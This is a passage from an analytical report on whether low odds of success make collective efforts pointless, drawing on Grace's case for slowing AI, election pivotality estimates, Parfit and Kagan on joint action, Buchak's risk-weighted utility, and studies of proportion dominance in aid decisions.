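A similar claim of futility is that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. In 2022, many people who feared that advanced AI might destroy humanity thought it hopeless to try to slow its development. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) with a list of technologies that seem to have been developed or used far more slowly than they could have been, because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although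 the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The first researchers able to recombine DNA paused some of their experiments and then agreed on rules for the rest. Few scientists anywhere try to genetically modify human babies, even without an explicit agreement between countries, and China imprisoned one who did.

Grace thinks that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Small obstacles can delay a technology for years, even when nobody is trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

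She also describes a habit of thought close to the fatalistic inference. People treat any pressure greater than zero as irresistible, so if they can't stop AI forever, they conclude that they can't usefully delay it. And they apply a double standard, dismissing a slowdown as too ambitious while working enthusiastically on making superhuman machines safe, which might be just as hard.

Grace's list shows that restraint is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how often restraint succeeds, because she chose examples where somebody had held the technology back. In several of them, such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food, some countries went ahead while others hesitated. That matters for AI, since one objection Grace lists is that a slowdown would hold back careful developers and leave the lead to reckless ones. On the other hand, a technology that nobody built leaves few records,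 so historians may undercount successful restraint. Grace claims no strong view on whether people should try to slow AI, but she thinks the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Several well-known AI professors signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No such pause followed, but the professors' signatures are evidence against one forecast on Grace's list, that convincing even AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity, was practically impossible.

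### The failures nobody remembers

The Berlin Wall, Fermi's ten per cent and the genetic researchers' pause make pessimists look foolish, but people tell these stories because of how they ended. If chain reactions had turned out to be impossible, hardly anyone would quote Fermi's conversation with Rabi.

Suppose 1,000 opposition movements each have a 1% chance of success, and experts estimate each chance at exactly 1%. About ten will succeed. Historians will write books about those ten, and in each book they will be able to quote an expert who thought the movement would almost certainly fail. The experts' estimates were correct, but readers who know only those books will conclude that experts are far too gloomy.

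Kuran's examples include some of the missing failures. He told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that the Tunisian revolution began when a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and that tens of earlier self-immolations had set off nothing. Scholars cite inequality and the repression of religion to explain Iran's revolution, but these were also present in many countries that had no revolution.

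The obvious way to check a low estimate is to look at how often similar attempts succeed, counting the failures. Yudkowsky reasonably worries that a sceptic can pick whatever group makes the idea look silly. Szilard, for example, belonged to the group of people who think the fate of the world depends on them. Most of them are wrong, but Szilard could point to the physics. A success rate is more informative when somebody chose the group before knowing the rate, and when nothing else is known that separates this case from the others.

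### Checking forecasts against results

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 2% likely happen about 2% of the time. In the best-known study of expert calibration, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over about two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time. That is a good reason to distrust a confident "never", but it doesn't mean that every hopeless cause has a 15% chance. Tetlock's questions usually offered about three possible answers, such as more, less or no change, so the outcomes that experts ruled out were seldom real long shots.

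Smaller probabilities are harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated reforms a 1% chance and none of them passes. That would happen 37% of the time if the forecaster is right and 13% of the time if the true chance is 2%, so the record hardly distinguishes a 1% chance from a 2% chance. By the rule of three in statistics, it would take about 3 million failures without a success to show that a chance was below one in a million. Nobody has such a record for political reforms, so a figure that small rests entirely on an argument, and its reliability depends on the chance that the argument is flawed.

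Pessimistic forecasts can also help to bring about the failures they predict, which makes a good record harder to interpret.

A moderate error in the estimate may not change the decision about the reform. On the logistic model, the campaign is worth its 20 units as long as the reform's chance is above about 0.8%. Supporters who think the 2% estimate could be off by a factor of two, making the true chance as low as 1%, should still campaign if they are right about the campaign's effect.

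## Is one person's share of a joint effort worth making?

The whole campaign raises the reform's chance of passing from 2% to 3%, but few people run a campaign alone. Suppose 1,000 volunteers share the work equally, each putting in 0.02 units of effort. Any of them might reason that the reform will probably fail and that their own part can't change that. This is probably the most common form of the fatalistic inference, and it combines a claim about the odds with a claim about the size of one person's part.

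Elections provide the best numbers for that second claim. A voter's pivotal chance is the probability that their ballot decides the result, which happens only if the other votes are evenly split.

### How often one vote decides

Nearly every American state gives all of its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins there, so one ballot decides the presidency only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and its electoral votes settle the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both chances a week before the 2008 election. They simulated the election 10,000 times from a forecast based on state polls, allowing for errors that shift many states the same way. For each state, they counted the simulations in which the other states left the candidates close enough for that state to decide the result. They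 then used only those simulations to estimate the chance of an exact tie in the state.

Large states are more likely to decide the election but less likely to have a tied vote. California had an 18% chance of deciding the election, but if it did, the chance of a tie there was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of deciding the election, but if it did, the chance of a tie was 1 in 70,000. A voter in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the highest in the country. The average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

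Eric Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) estimates the chance that one vote would decide the election. In Nate Silver's forecast, one extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by about 2 points. Dividing 2% by 68,000 gives each vote there a 1 in 3.4 million chance. Neyman's estimate is 1 in 6 million for a voter in a typical swing state and about 1 in 28 million for the average American voter. He made these estimates about two months before the election. A week before it, when the race was still close and Pennsylvania was still the state most likely to decide it, he put the chance there at about 1 in a million.

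Neyman also warns against inferring from past results that one vote has a much larger chance of deciding an election. Fewer than 100,000 votes in the right states would have reversed three of the six elections from 2000 to 2020. But nobody knows beforehand how close an election will be or which states will decide it. In 2016, a leading forecast rated votes in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire as the most powerful, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

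Some people object that a single vote never decides an election, because officials would recount any result that close. Gelman and his co-authors reject this. Suppose recounts and lawsuits make the result uncertain whenever the margin is within 500 votes either way, and each extra vote in that range adds a tenth of a percentage point to a candidate's chance of winning. Each vote in that range then has a thousandth of the effect of a vote that breaks a tie, but the margin is about 1,000 times as likely to fall in the range as to be an exact tie. The expected effect of a vote is therefore about the same.

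### What a vote is worth

In the Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* (2018), Gelman supposes that the better candidate would improve life for the average American by the equivalent of $100. For 300 million people, that is $30 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of producing that benefit is worth $3,000, far more than an hour of most people's time.

| Voter | Pivotal chance | Expected value of the vote |
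|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2024 (Neyman's first estimate) | 1 in 3.4 million | about $8,800 |
| New Mexico, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | $3,000 |
| Average American, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $500 |
| New York, California or Texas, 2008 | roughly 1 in a billion | $30 |

Almost all of this benefit goes to other people. A voter in New Mexico who counted only their own $100 would value the vote at a thousandth of a cent, so voting to change the result makes sense only for people who care about others. Voters may also be wrong about the candidates. Someone who is 60% sure which candidate is better, and thinks the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, should value the New Mexico vote at $600 (60% of $3,000 minus 40% of $3,000).

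A chance of 1 in 10 million is below the thresholds that Buffon and Condorcet proposed for ignoring small chances, so anyone who adopted their rules would need another reason to vote.

### When one side is far ahead

The chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks when there is a clear favourite, because a tie would then be a large surprise. Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) shows how small this chance can get if the forecast has a single peak, meaning that results become steadily less likely the further they are from the most likely one.

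Suppose there are *n* voters and the underdog has a chance *u* of winning. The underdog wins in about *n*/2 of the possible counts, those past the halfway mark. The peak is on the favourite's side, so none of these counts is more likely than a tie. The chance of a tie must therefore be at least their average, which is *u* divided by *n*/2:

pivotal chance ≥ 2*u*/*n*.

In an election with a million voters, this gives each voter at least a 1 in a million chance of deciding the result if the race is even, 1 in 5 million if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1 in 50 million if that chance is 1%. As in the logistic model, poor odds reduce a voter's influence roughly in proportion, and they reduce it equally for both sides, since a tie is the same event for each.

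If everyone affected by an election votes, its size doesn't change the expected benefit of a vote, because doubling the number of voters halves the chance of deciding the result but doubles the number of people who benefit. Ord concludes that voting is worthwhile roughly when the preferred candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than the voter gives up by voting. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Zach Barnett requires the average benefit to be at least twice what the voter gives up.

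Some published estimates are vastly smaller than Ord's minimum. According to Barnett, the philosopher Jason Brennan calculated that a vote for a candidate who would be a financial wizard in office was worth $4.77 × 10<sup>−2650</sup>. Brennan treated each voter as an independent weighted coin. If 100 million people each have a 50.5% chance of voting for the favourite, the favourite's expected lead is a million votes. Chance would typically move that lead by only about 10,000, so an upset is all but impossible even though the race looks close. *Utilitarianism and Voting* points out that Brennan's figure implies an upset as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Real upsets are far more common, because polls can be wrong about all voters at once. Brennan has since accepted that such estimates are too low.

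Where an election really is one-sided, the estimated chance that one vote will be decisive depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks large surprises are. Gelman and his co-authors used a bell-shaped curve that allows for more large surprises than the normal curve. Using it instead of the normal curve changed their estimate for Ohio only from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. For the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly for Democrats, it changed the estimate from 5 × 10<sup>−85</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Even the larger estimate makes a vote there worth only 6 cents.

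A commenter on Neyman's post notes that parties study margins of victory when they choose candidates and policies. A vote in a safe state may therefore have a small effect on future elections, even if it has no chance of deciding the current one.

### Small chances and sets of acts

In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argues that ignoring small chances is one of the mistakes people make about joint effort. He allows that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a very large number of people or when they take it a very large number of times. A nuclear engineer faces the second case if a reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors, each containing 1,000 such components, people would take that risk a million times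 in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A voter's tiny chance of deciding an election matters because the result affects a very large number of people.

Another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say he would have died anyway, yet together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. A set of acts can also benefit people together, even if no single act in it makes a difference.

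Not everyone who joins an effort deserves credit for an equal part of the result. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) adapts one of Parfit's examples, in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each person counts as saving five, the fifth seems right to join the other four instead of saving one other person who will otherwise die, but joining saves no additional lives. Parfit avoids this result by counting only the smallest group whose members would have changed the outcome by all acting differently.

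Parfit's principle about benefiting people together applies only if each person believes that enough others will act, so volunteers who doubt that the campaign will find enough people can't simply appeal to what they would all achieve together. Kagan adds that it is unclear how a group's duty passes to its members, or what a member should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own duties.

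### The butcher's twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan thinks the ordinary expected-value calculation can explain most of these cases without group duties. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken, on the assumption that the bird suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it. Although that chicken is already dead, buying it may lead the butcher to order more. If the butcher orders a new crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold, one purchase in every 25 triggers an order. A buyer who has no idea how many have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is one chicken on average. The size of the crate doesn't change this average, because a purchase is less likely to trigger an order for a larger crate, but the order contains proportionally more birds.

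Strictly, whether one purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 do, none of them could have prevented it, not even the fiftieth customer, because someone else would have been the fiftieth instead. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy a chicken that day therefore does no harm by buying one.

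Pollution seems harder to treat this way. Kagan imagines thousands of factories whose tall chimneys spread poison so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from each. Together they make people ill, but one molecule more or less seems to make no difference to anyone's health. He suspects that many such cases have hidden triggers, points at which one more molecule makes someone ill. Damage from a warmer climate can also have triggers, since a flood does little harm until the water rises over a wall.

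Kagan goes further and argues that small changes can't add up to a noticeable one unless at least one of them is noticeable. In an example adapted from Parfit, a torturer's machine has 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount the victim supposedly can't feel. With no switches on, he says he isn't in pain, and with all of them on, he says he is. If his answer never changed from one switch to the next, it couldn't change over the whole series, so at least one switch must make a difference he can notice. But a changed answer may not prove a changed feeling, since someone on the border of discomfort might give different answers to the same sensation.

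### Shirts, cattle and power stations

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that buyers usually know more than Kagan allows. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A purchase would add one shirt to production on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. If monthly sales are normally distributed around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, a purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average.

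The purchase could matter only if the total were far from where everyone expects it, as with a vote in the District of Columbia. Budolfson thinks that food supply chains resemble Richard's business. Shops and wholesalers always discard some meat or sell it for pet food, and this slack absorbs one person's choice. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by looking at their land, their finances and the price of feed, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects their decisions. Similarly, he thinks that switching off the lights at home slightly changes the voltage in the neighbourhood but almost certainly doesn't change how much electricity the power stations produce. On this view, the expected effect of one person's choice is much closer to zero than to the average effect.

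Budolfson's example shows that the expected effect of an act doesn't always equal the average effect, but not how often the two are far apart. In a passage Budolfson quotes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard observes that the effect of many acts is the sum of the effects of adding them one at a time. So if a million households reduce the output of power stations by switching off their lights, some of those households must make a difference, and one household's effect can be near zero only if others have more than the average effect. Anyone who claims to have no influence therefore needs a reason to think they are far from a tipping point. Richard's customers have such a reason, because his sales always stay within a range that doesn't include his only tipping point.

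Waste alone doesn't stop a shop's orders from following its sales. A shop that always orders 10% more chickens than it sold the week before throws away plenty of meat, but it still orders more when it sells more. Slack hides the effect of a purchase only where the slack stays the same size whatever people buy, or where producers have another fixed limit, such as the number of cattle their land can feed. Norcross, whose own version of the argument Budolfson attacks, replies that such objections don't undermine the expected-value calculations that he and Kagan made. In his version, one person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, an average of 25, as many as that person would have eaten. The dispute is largely about how farms and shops respond to demand.

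This difficulty applies only partly to emissions. Switching off a lamp reduces emissions only if a power station burns less fuel in response, but leaving the car at home directly keeps its exhaust out of the air. Somebody else may still burn the petrol saved, so the total effect depends partly on the market in both cases.

### Helping without making the difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She rejects the assumption, shared by Kagan and Budolfson, that someone has reason to contribute for the sake of an outcome only if their act might make a difference to it. She discusses Parfit's example in which 10,000 people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. The men will share the water equally, so none of them could notice the effect of one pint. Yet each person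 who pours seems to help relieve the men's thirst.

Nefsky adds a condition so that pointless contributions don't count as help. When a person acts, it must still be possible that the outcome won't come about, at least partly because too few people act in that way. Pouring a pint into a water cart therefore doesn't help if the cart already holds enough for everyone, but it does help if the supply might still fall short, even if no single pint could be decisive.

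This explains why a volunteer who expects to make no difference need not think their work is pointless. But it gives little guidance about how much the work is worth. Suppose a volunteer can help the campaign without changing its chances, or spend the same hour teaching a child who would otherwise have no lesson. Both count as helping, but only the lesson leaves somebody better off than they would have been. Nefsky's account also supports joining a long shot less than joining a probable success, because people can't have helped to pass a reform that never passed. This reform has a 97 percent chance of failing.

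### Two questions about 1,000 volunteers

A volunteer who thinks "it probably won't pass, and I can't change that" confuses whether the group should try with whether their own part changes the group's chance. The campaign gains 50 units and uses up 20, so the group should try. Whether one volunteer should take part depends on how the campaign's effect varies with its size.

| How the campaign works | Points one volunteer adds | Expected gain | After their cost of 0.02 |
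|---|---|---|---|
| Every volunteer adds the same amount | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| It needs 1,000 people, and exactly 999 others will come | 1 | 50 | 49.98 |
| It needs 1,000, and the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,999 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| It needs 1,000, and 1,200 others will come | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| It needs 1,000, and about 300 others will come | practically 0 | practically 0 | −0.02 |

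When exactly 1,000 people come, each can truthfully claim to have gained 50 units, although the whole campaign gained only 50. People therefore can't find their own contribution by dividing the total. When 1,200 others come, an extra volunteer adds nothing and could do more good elsewhere, but if 201 of the others left for the same reason, the campaign would fail. The table also leaves out the people a volunteer recruits. If joining might bring in others, as in Granovetter's crowd, one person may add much more than their own work.

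One person's share can also be worth making when the joint effort as a whole is not. The weak campaign, which adds only 0.1 points, gains 5 units and takes 20 units of effort, so nobody should organise it. But if it needs 1,000 people and 999 are going ahead regardless, the last volunteer secures the 5-unit gain with 0.02 units of effort. If the others would still listen, persuading them to stop would be better than joining them, because it would save a net 15 units.

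*A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) is a post on Gelman's blog about Ord's proof. In the comments, one reader argues that voting must be rational because the result would be worse if all rational people stayed at home. This answers whether the group should vote, but the reader treats it as settling whether each member should. Gelman replies that different people can reasonably make different decisions, and that a voter who cares about others can have good reason to vote if the stakes are high and the race looks close. He adds that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, although up to 20 million people vote there. This doesn't contradict Ord, because the minimum probability in his proof is lower when the underdog is less likely to win.

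Organisers can bring the two answers closer together by asking people to sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least 1,000 people sign, including the signer. In the third row of the table, a volunteer would then give up 0.02 units only about half the time, when enough people had signed, and would still take part whenever their contribution was decisive. The expected net gain would rise from 0.005 to 0.015.

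## Is a gain near zero worth less than a gain near certainty?

So far, this report has treated every percentage point as worth the same. By expected value, raising the reform's chance from 0% to 1% gains 50 units, and so does raising it from 99% to 100%. Many people would say that the last point is worth more, because it makes success certain, while the first leaves the reform almost sure to fail. If they are right, the critics' main objection to the fatalistic inference is weaker than it looked, because the reform's starting chance cancelled out of the expected-value rule only on the assumption that every point counts equally.

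### Weighting the chance of doing at least so well

The American philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows a rational person to value the last point more. "Utility" here means value in the units used so far. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) names three components of a rational decision: how good the possible results are, how probable they are, and the person's attitude to risk. The expected-value rule leaves out the third.

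*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post, derives the theory from a less familiar way of calculating expected value. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of giving you 10 units, a 30% chance of 20 and a 20% chance of 60. The usual sum is 5 + 6 + 12 = 23. You can get the same answer by ranking the results from worst to best and adding up the improvements, each multiplied by your chance of getting it.

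1. You are sure to get at least 10.
2. You have a 50% chance of getting at least 20, which is 10 more, so add 5.
3. You have a 20% chance of getting 60, which is another 40, so add 8.

Buchak keeps these steps but applies a function *r* to each chance of doing at least so well. If the results are worth *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub>, from worst to best, and *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>3</sub> are the chances of getting at least the second and at least the third, the project is worth

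*u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*P*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*P*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>).

The function must rise steadily from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, but its shape may differ from person to person. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p* follows the expected-value rule. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which turns the 50% into 25% and the 20% into 4%, so the project is worth only 10 + 2.5 + 1.6 = 14.1. According to *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), a result's weight depends on its position in the gamble as well as its probability.

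Buchak's discount is different from the ordinary reason for caution about money, which is that a second million adds less to most people's lives than the first. The reform's 5,000 units already measure how good it would be, so her discount is in addition to any such adjustment.

With *p*², the step from 0% to 1% counts for 0.0001 and the step from 98% to 99% for 0.0197, nearly 200 times as much. The reform's 2% chance counts as 0.0004, worth 2 units, and its 3% chance as 0.0009, worth 4.5. The campaign therefore gains 2.5 units for a cost of 20, and a person with this attitude should not run it. The rule has become

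[*r*(*p* + *d*) − *r*(*p*)] × *V* > *c*,

and *p* no longer cancels out. For someone with *p*², a one-point gain is worth 20 units only if the reform already has a chance of about 19.5% or more.

So on this theory poor odds can be a reason to decline a campaign, even when everyone agrees about its effect. But they can't make the campaign pointless. Since *r* always rises, a higher chance is always worth something.

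### How much caution it takes

A person whose function is *p*² is very cautious and values an even chance of 100 units at only 25. If someone values that chance at 40 and their function is also a power of *p*, the exponent is about 1.32, and for them the campaign gains almost exactly the 20 units it uses. Anyone less cautious than this person should campaign.

The same attitude makes some unlikely events more important. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing something worth 5,000 units, and a precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The chance of keeping it would rise from 98% to 99%, which is worth 98.5 units to somebody who weights a probability *p* as *p*², almost twice its expected value. Somebody who drops the reform out of this kind of caution should therefore spend more than an expected-value maximiser on guarding against unlikely disasters.

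Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* calls this "avoiding the worst", models it with Buchak's theory, and distinguishes it from an aversion to one's own actions doing no good. People with that second aversion look only at the difference they make, so they would give up because their work will probably change nothing. For them the campaign is a 1% chance of gaining 5,000 units, which is worth half a unit under *p*², and it would be worth the same if it raised the reform's chance from 60% to 61%.

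### Is this kind of caution rational?

Buchak's theory permits a pattern of choice that the expected-value rule forbids. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers pairs of bets on how much the Dow Jones share index would change from one day's close to the next. Each manager chose one bet from each pair.

| | Difference below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
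| Pair 1, safer bet | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Pair 1, riskier bet | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Pair 2, safer bet | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Pair 2, riskier bet | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the difference is below 30, so it seems that this column shouldn't affect the choice. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, yet 53% of the managers took the safer bet in pair 1 and the riskier one in pair 2. No way of valuing money makes both choices fit the expected-value rule. But suppose the three columns have probabilities of 80%, 5% and 15%. Someone with *p*² who values money in proportion to its amount would value the bets in pair 1 at $25,000 and about $23,700, and those in pair 2 at $1,000 and about $1,700, and so would choose as most of the managers did.

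Buchak's defence is that looking at one column at a time misses features of the whole bet. The safer bet in pair 1 guarantees $25,000, while nothing in pair 2 guarantees anything, and a person may reasonably care about that guarantee. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, that the gap between the older theory and people's actual choices may be irrelevant to what they ought to choose. The managers' choices show that the pattern is common among people who handle risk for a living, but Buchak still needs the argument about guarantees to show that it is sensible.

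Buchak's theory also has some odd results. Someone who weights a probability *p* as *p*² is indifferent between a sure 25 units and an even chance of 100. If a coin toss decided which of the two they got, they would have a 50% chance of 25 units, a 25% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of nothing, which they would value at only 18.75. They would give up 6 units to avoid the toss, even though they like both options equally. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that the standard theory rules out reasonable preferences, but they think her theory has faults too and defend a different way of weighting results.

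The most important oddity for long shots appears when there are many of them. Take the hundred unrelated reforms again, each with a 2% chance that a campaign would raise to 3%. Someone with *p*² who considers the campaigns one at a time should refuse every one, because each means giving up 20 units to gain 2.5. But they should accept all hundred as a package, which gains about 4,100 units for 2,000, because several reforms are quite likely to pass and the function shrinks likely results much less.

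A defender can say that people should evaluate together the risks they expect to face together. That is reasonable, but it removes much of the support for quitting. Few people support only one cause in their lives, and the reform's supporters are usually not the only people working to improve their country. So the case for giving up holds mainly for someone who treats this campaign as an isolated bet. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt asks whether one function *r* should govern all of a person's choices. If it need not, a person's nervousness about a coin toss is weak evidence of how they should weigh a 2% chance of reform.

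### When other people have most to gain

Most of the reform's benefits would go to people other than the campaigners. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious with their own welfare, but should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare when they choose between gambles that affect others. Snowden (2015) had already concluded that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are purely altruistic.

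An example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose 5,000 people need help worth one unit each. A group can either help 50 of them, chosen by lot, or take a 1% chance of helping all 5,000. Either way, each person has a 1% chance of being helped. A group that weights a probability *p* as *p*² values the first option at 50 units and the second at half a unit, so it strongly prefers an option that is no better for any of the 5,000. A defender of this weighting can reply that an outcome in which nobody gets help is especially bad, and that a group may care about avoiding it even if no individual's chances improve.

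Buchak leaves open whether such choices should follow the giver's attitude to risk, the attitude of the people the giver wants to help, or a single attitude that everyone should adopt when acting for others. Because many people are cautious, she expects several of these answers to favour caution, and she thinks there may be a good case that caution is required. But if the beneficiaries' attitude should count, campaigners would have to find out what it is. People who are badly off without the reform may be much keener to take a 3% chance than the volunteers who would have to work for it.

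### How people weigh chances in practice

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found in *Prospect theory* that people usually give probabilities less weight than they deserve, but give small ones too much. People also value a sure result much more than a very probable one (the certainty effect), so the last step to 100% seems especially large. The extra weight they give to small chances may help explain why they buy lottery tickets and insurance.

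Tversky and Kahneman later measured both tendencies more precisely. They had 25 graduate students without special training in decision theory choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value. A 10% chance was worth $20, so the first percentage point added as much as the next nine together. A 99% chance was worth $188, so the last percentage point added $12.

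To describe the whole pattern they fitted a formula for the weight that people give to a chance *p* of a gain:

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>.

The median value of γ was 0.61. At that value, a 2% chance gets a weight of about 8.1% and a 3% chance about 10.1%, so the campaign's one-point gain feels like a gain of about two points.

| Step | Points by expected value | Points with *p*² | Points with Tversky and Kahneman's formula |
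|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 5.5 |
| 2% to 3% | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.97 | 4.1 |
| 99% to 100% | 1 | 1.99 | 8.8 |

On these figures, the typical student would find the campaign more attractive than its expected value implies. If we treat value as proportional to units, the gain feels like nearly 100 units instead of 50. The students' choices favoured the gamble over its expected value 78% of the time when the chance of winning was 10% or less, but only 10% of the time when it was 50% or more.

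The formula needs caution here, because it fits the data well only between 5% and 95%, and the reform's chances lie just below that range. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Most people in a study that Tversky and Kahneman cite preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 combined with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. Together these choices imply that the step from 1% to 2% counts for more than the step from 33% to 34%.

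People may still dismiss a gain from 2% to 3% because, as Tversky and Kahneman observe, they sometimes neglect very small chances altogether instead of exaggerating them. The same person might therefore overvalue a lottery ticket and dismiss a campaign. The certainty effect also matters when people compare causes, because a campaign that turns a 99% chance into a sure thing feels more than four times as valuable as one that turns 2% into 3%. People choosing between the two may abandon the long shot because it looks small beside the alternative, even though they would have overvalued it on its own.

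### Help that meets a small share of a need

Another possible explanation is that people judge a benefit by how much of the problem it solves. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with water-purifying equipment to Rwandan refugees who were dying for lack of clean water. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in either of two camps. It would raise the share of the water need that was met by 45 percentage points in a camp of 11,000, but by only 2 points in a camp of 250,000. The researchers left out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in the small camp. The rest rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one, and would send it 93% of the time to the small camp but only 59% to the large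 one.

The experiment also varied how much of the need other countries had already met. In the large camp, the plane raised the share of need met either from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95%. Students rated the plane as somewhat more beneficial where more of the need had already been met (5.73 against 5.27, averaged over both camp sizes). But they would send it about as often to camps with little earlier aid (75% of the time) as to camps with a lot (77%). So the share of the need that the plane itself met mattered much more than how much had already been met.

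In a different task, another 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the number rose with the number of people the disease killed. This group's median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The median for students who gave the same number for every disease was 100. When the students then saw the treatments' results side by side, most of them ranked first the treatment that saved the most lives, though it saved the smallest share.

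Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, ran five new studies with 4,799 people. Two repeated the experiment with the planes and found the same preference for the small camp. The other three repeated an experiment in which 54 students had compared aid for a large or small camp with programmes in their own country, such as road repairs. Those students had slightly favoured the small camp, but all three repetitions found a preference for the large camp, where aid would save a smaller share of people. The effect seems to depend on what people compare the aid with.

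*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) gives the clearest evidence of this. People who read about only one medical project rated it on a 100-point scale, giving 73 to treating 4 of 4 patients and 44 to treating 6 of 100. When people chose between the two projects, 46% chose the one that treated 4. In a similar study, 38% chose treating 4 of 5 patients over treating 6 of 100. But when both projects treated 6 people, 84% chose the one that treated everybody in need. People use the share treated to break ties, and when they see only one project, they judge it by the share instead of the number.

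*Proportion dominance*, a set of four studies, includes a choice between saving 225 of 300 people and saving 230 of 920. After thinking about it, most participants agreed that preferring the larger share was a mistake when it meant saving fewer people.

People may also get less pleasure from solving part of a problem when they cannot solve the rest. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and asked how much of it they would donate. Students who read about one hungry child were willing to give 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, and learned that their money would go to one or the other, were willing to give 20.2. In a larger American study, 543 people rated the "warm glow" they would feel from helping a child. The average rating was 54.9 out of 100 for a child pictured alone and 47.1 for a child pictured with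 six others whom they could not help.

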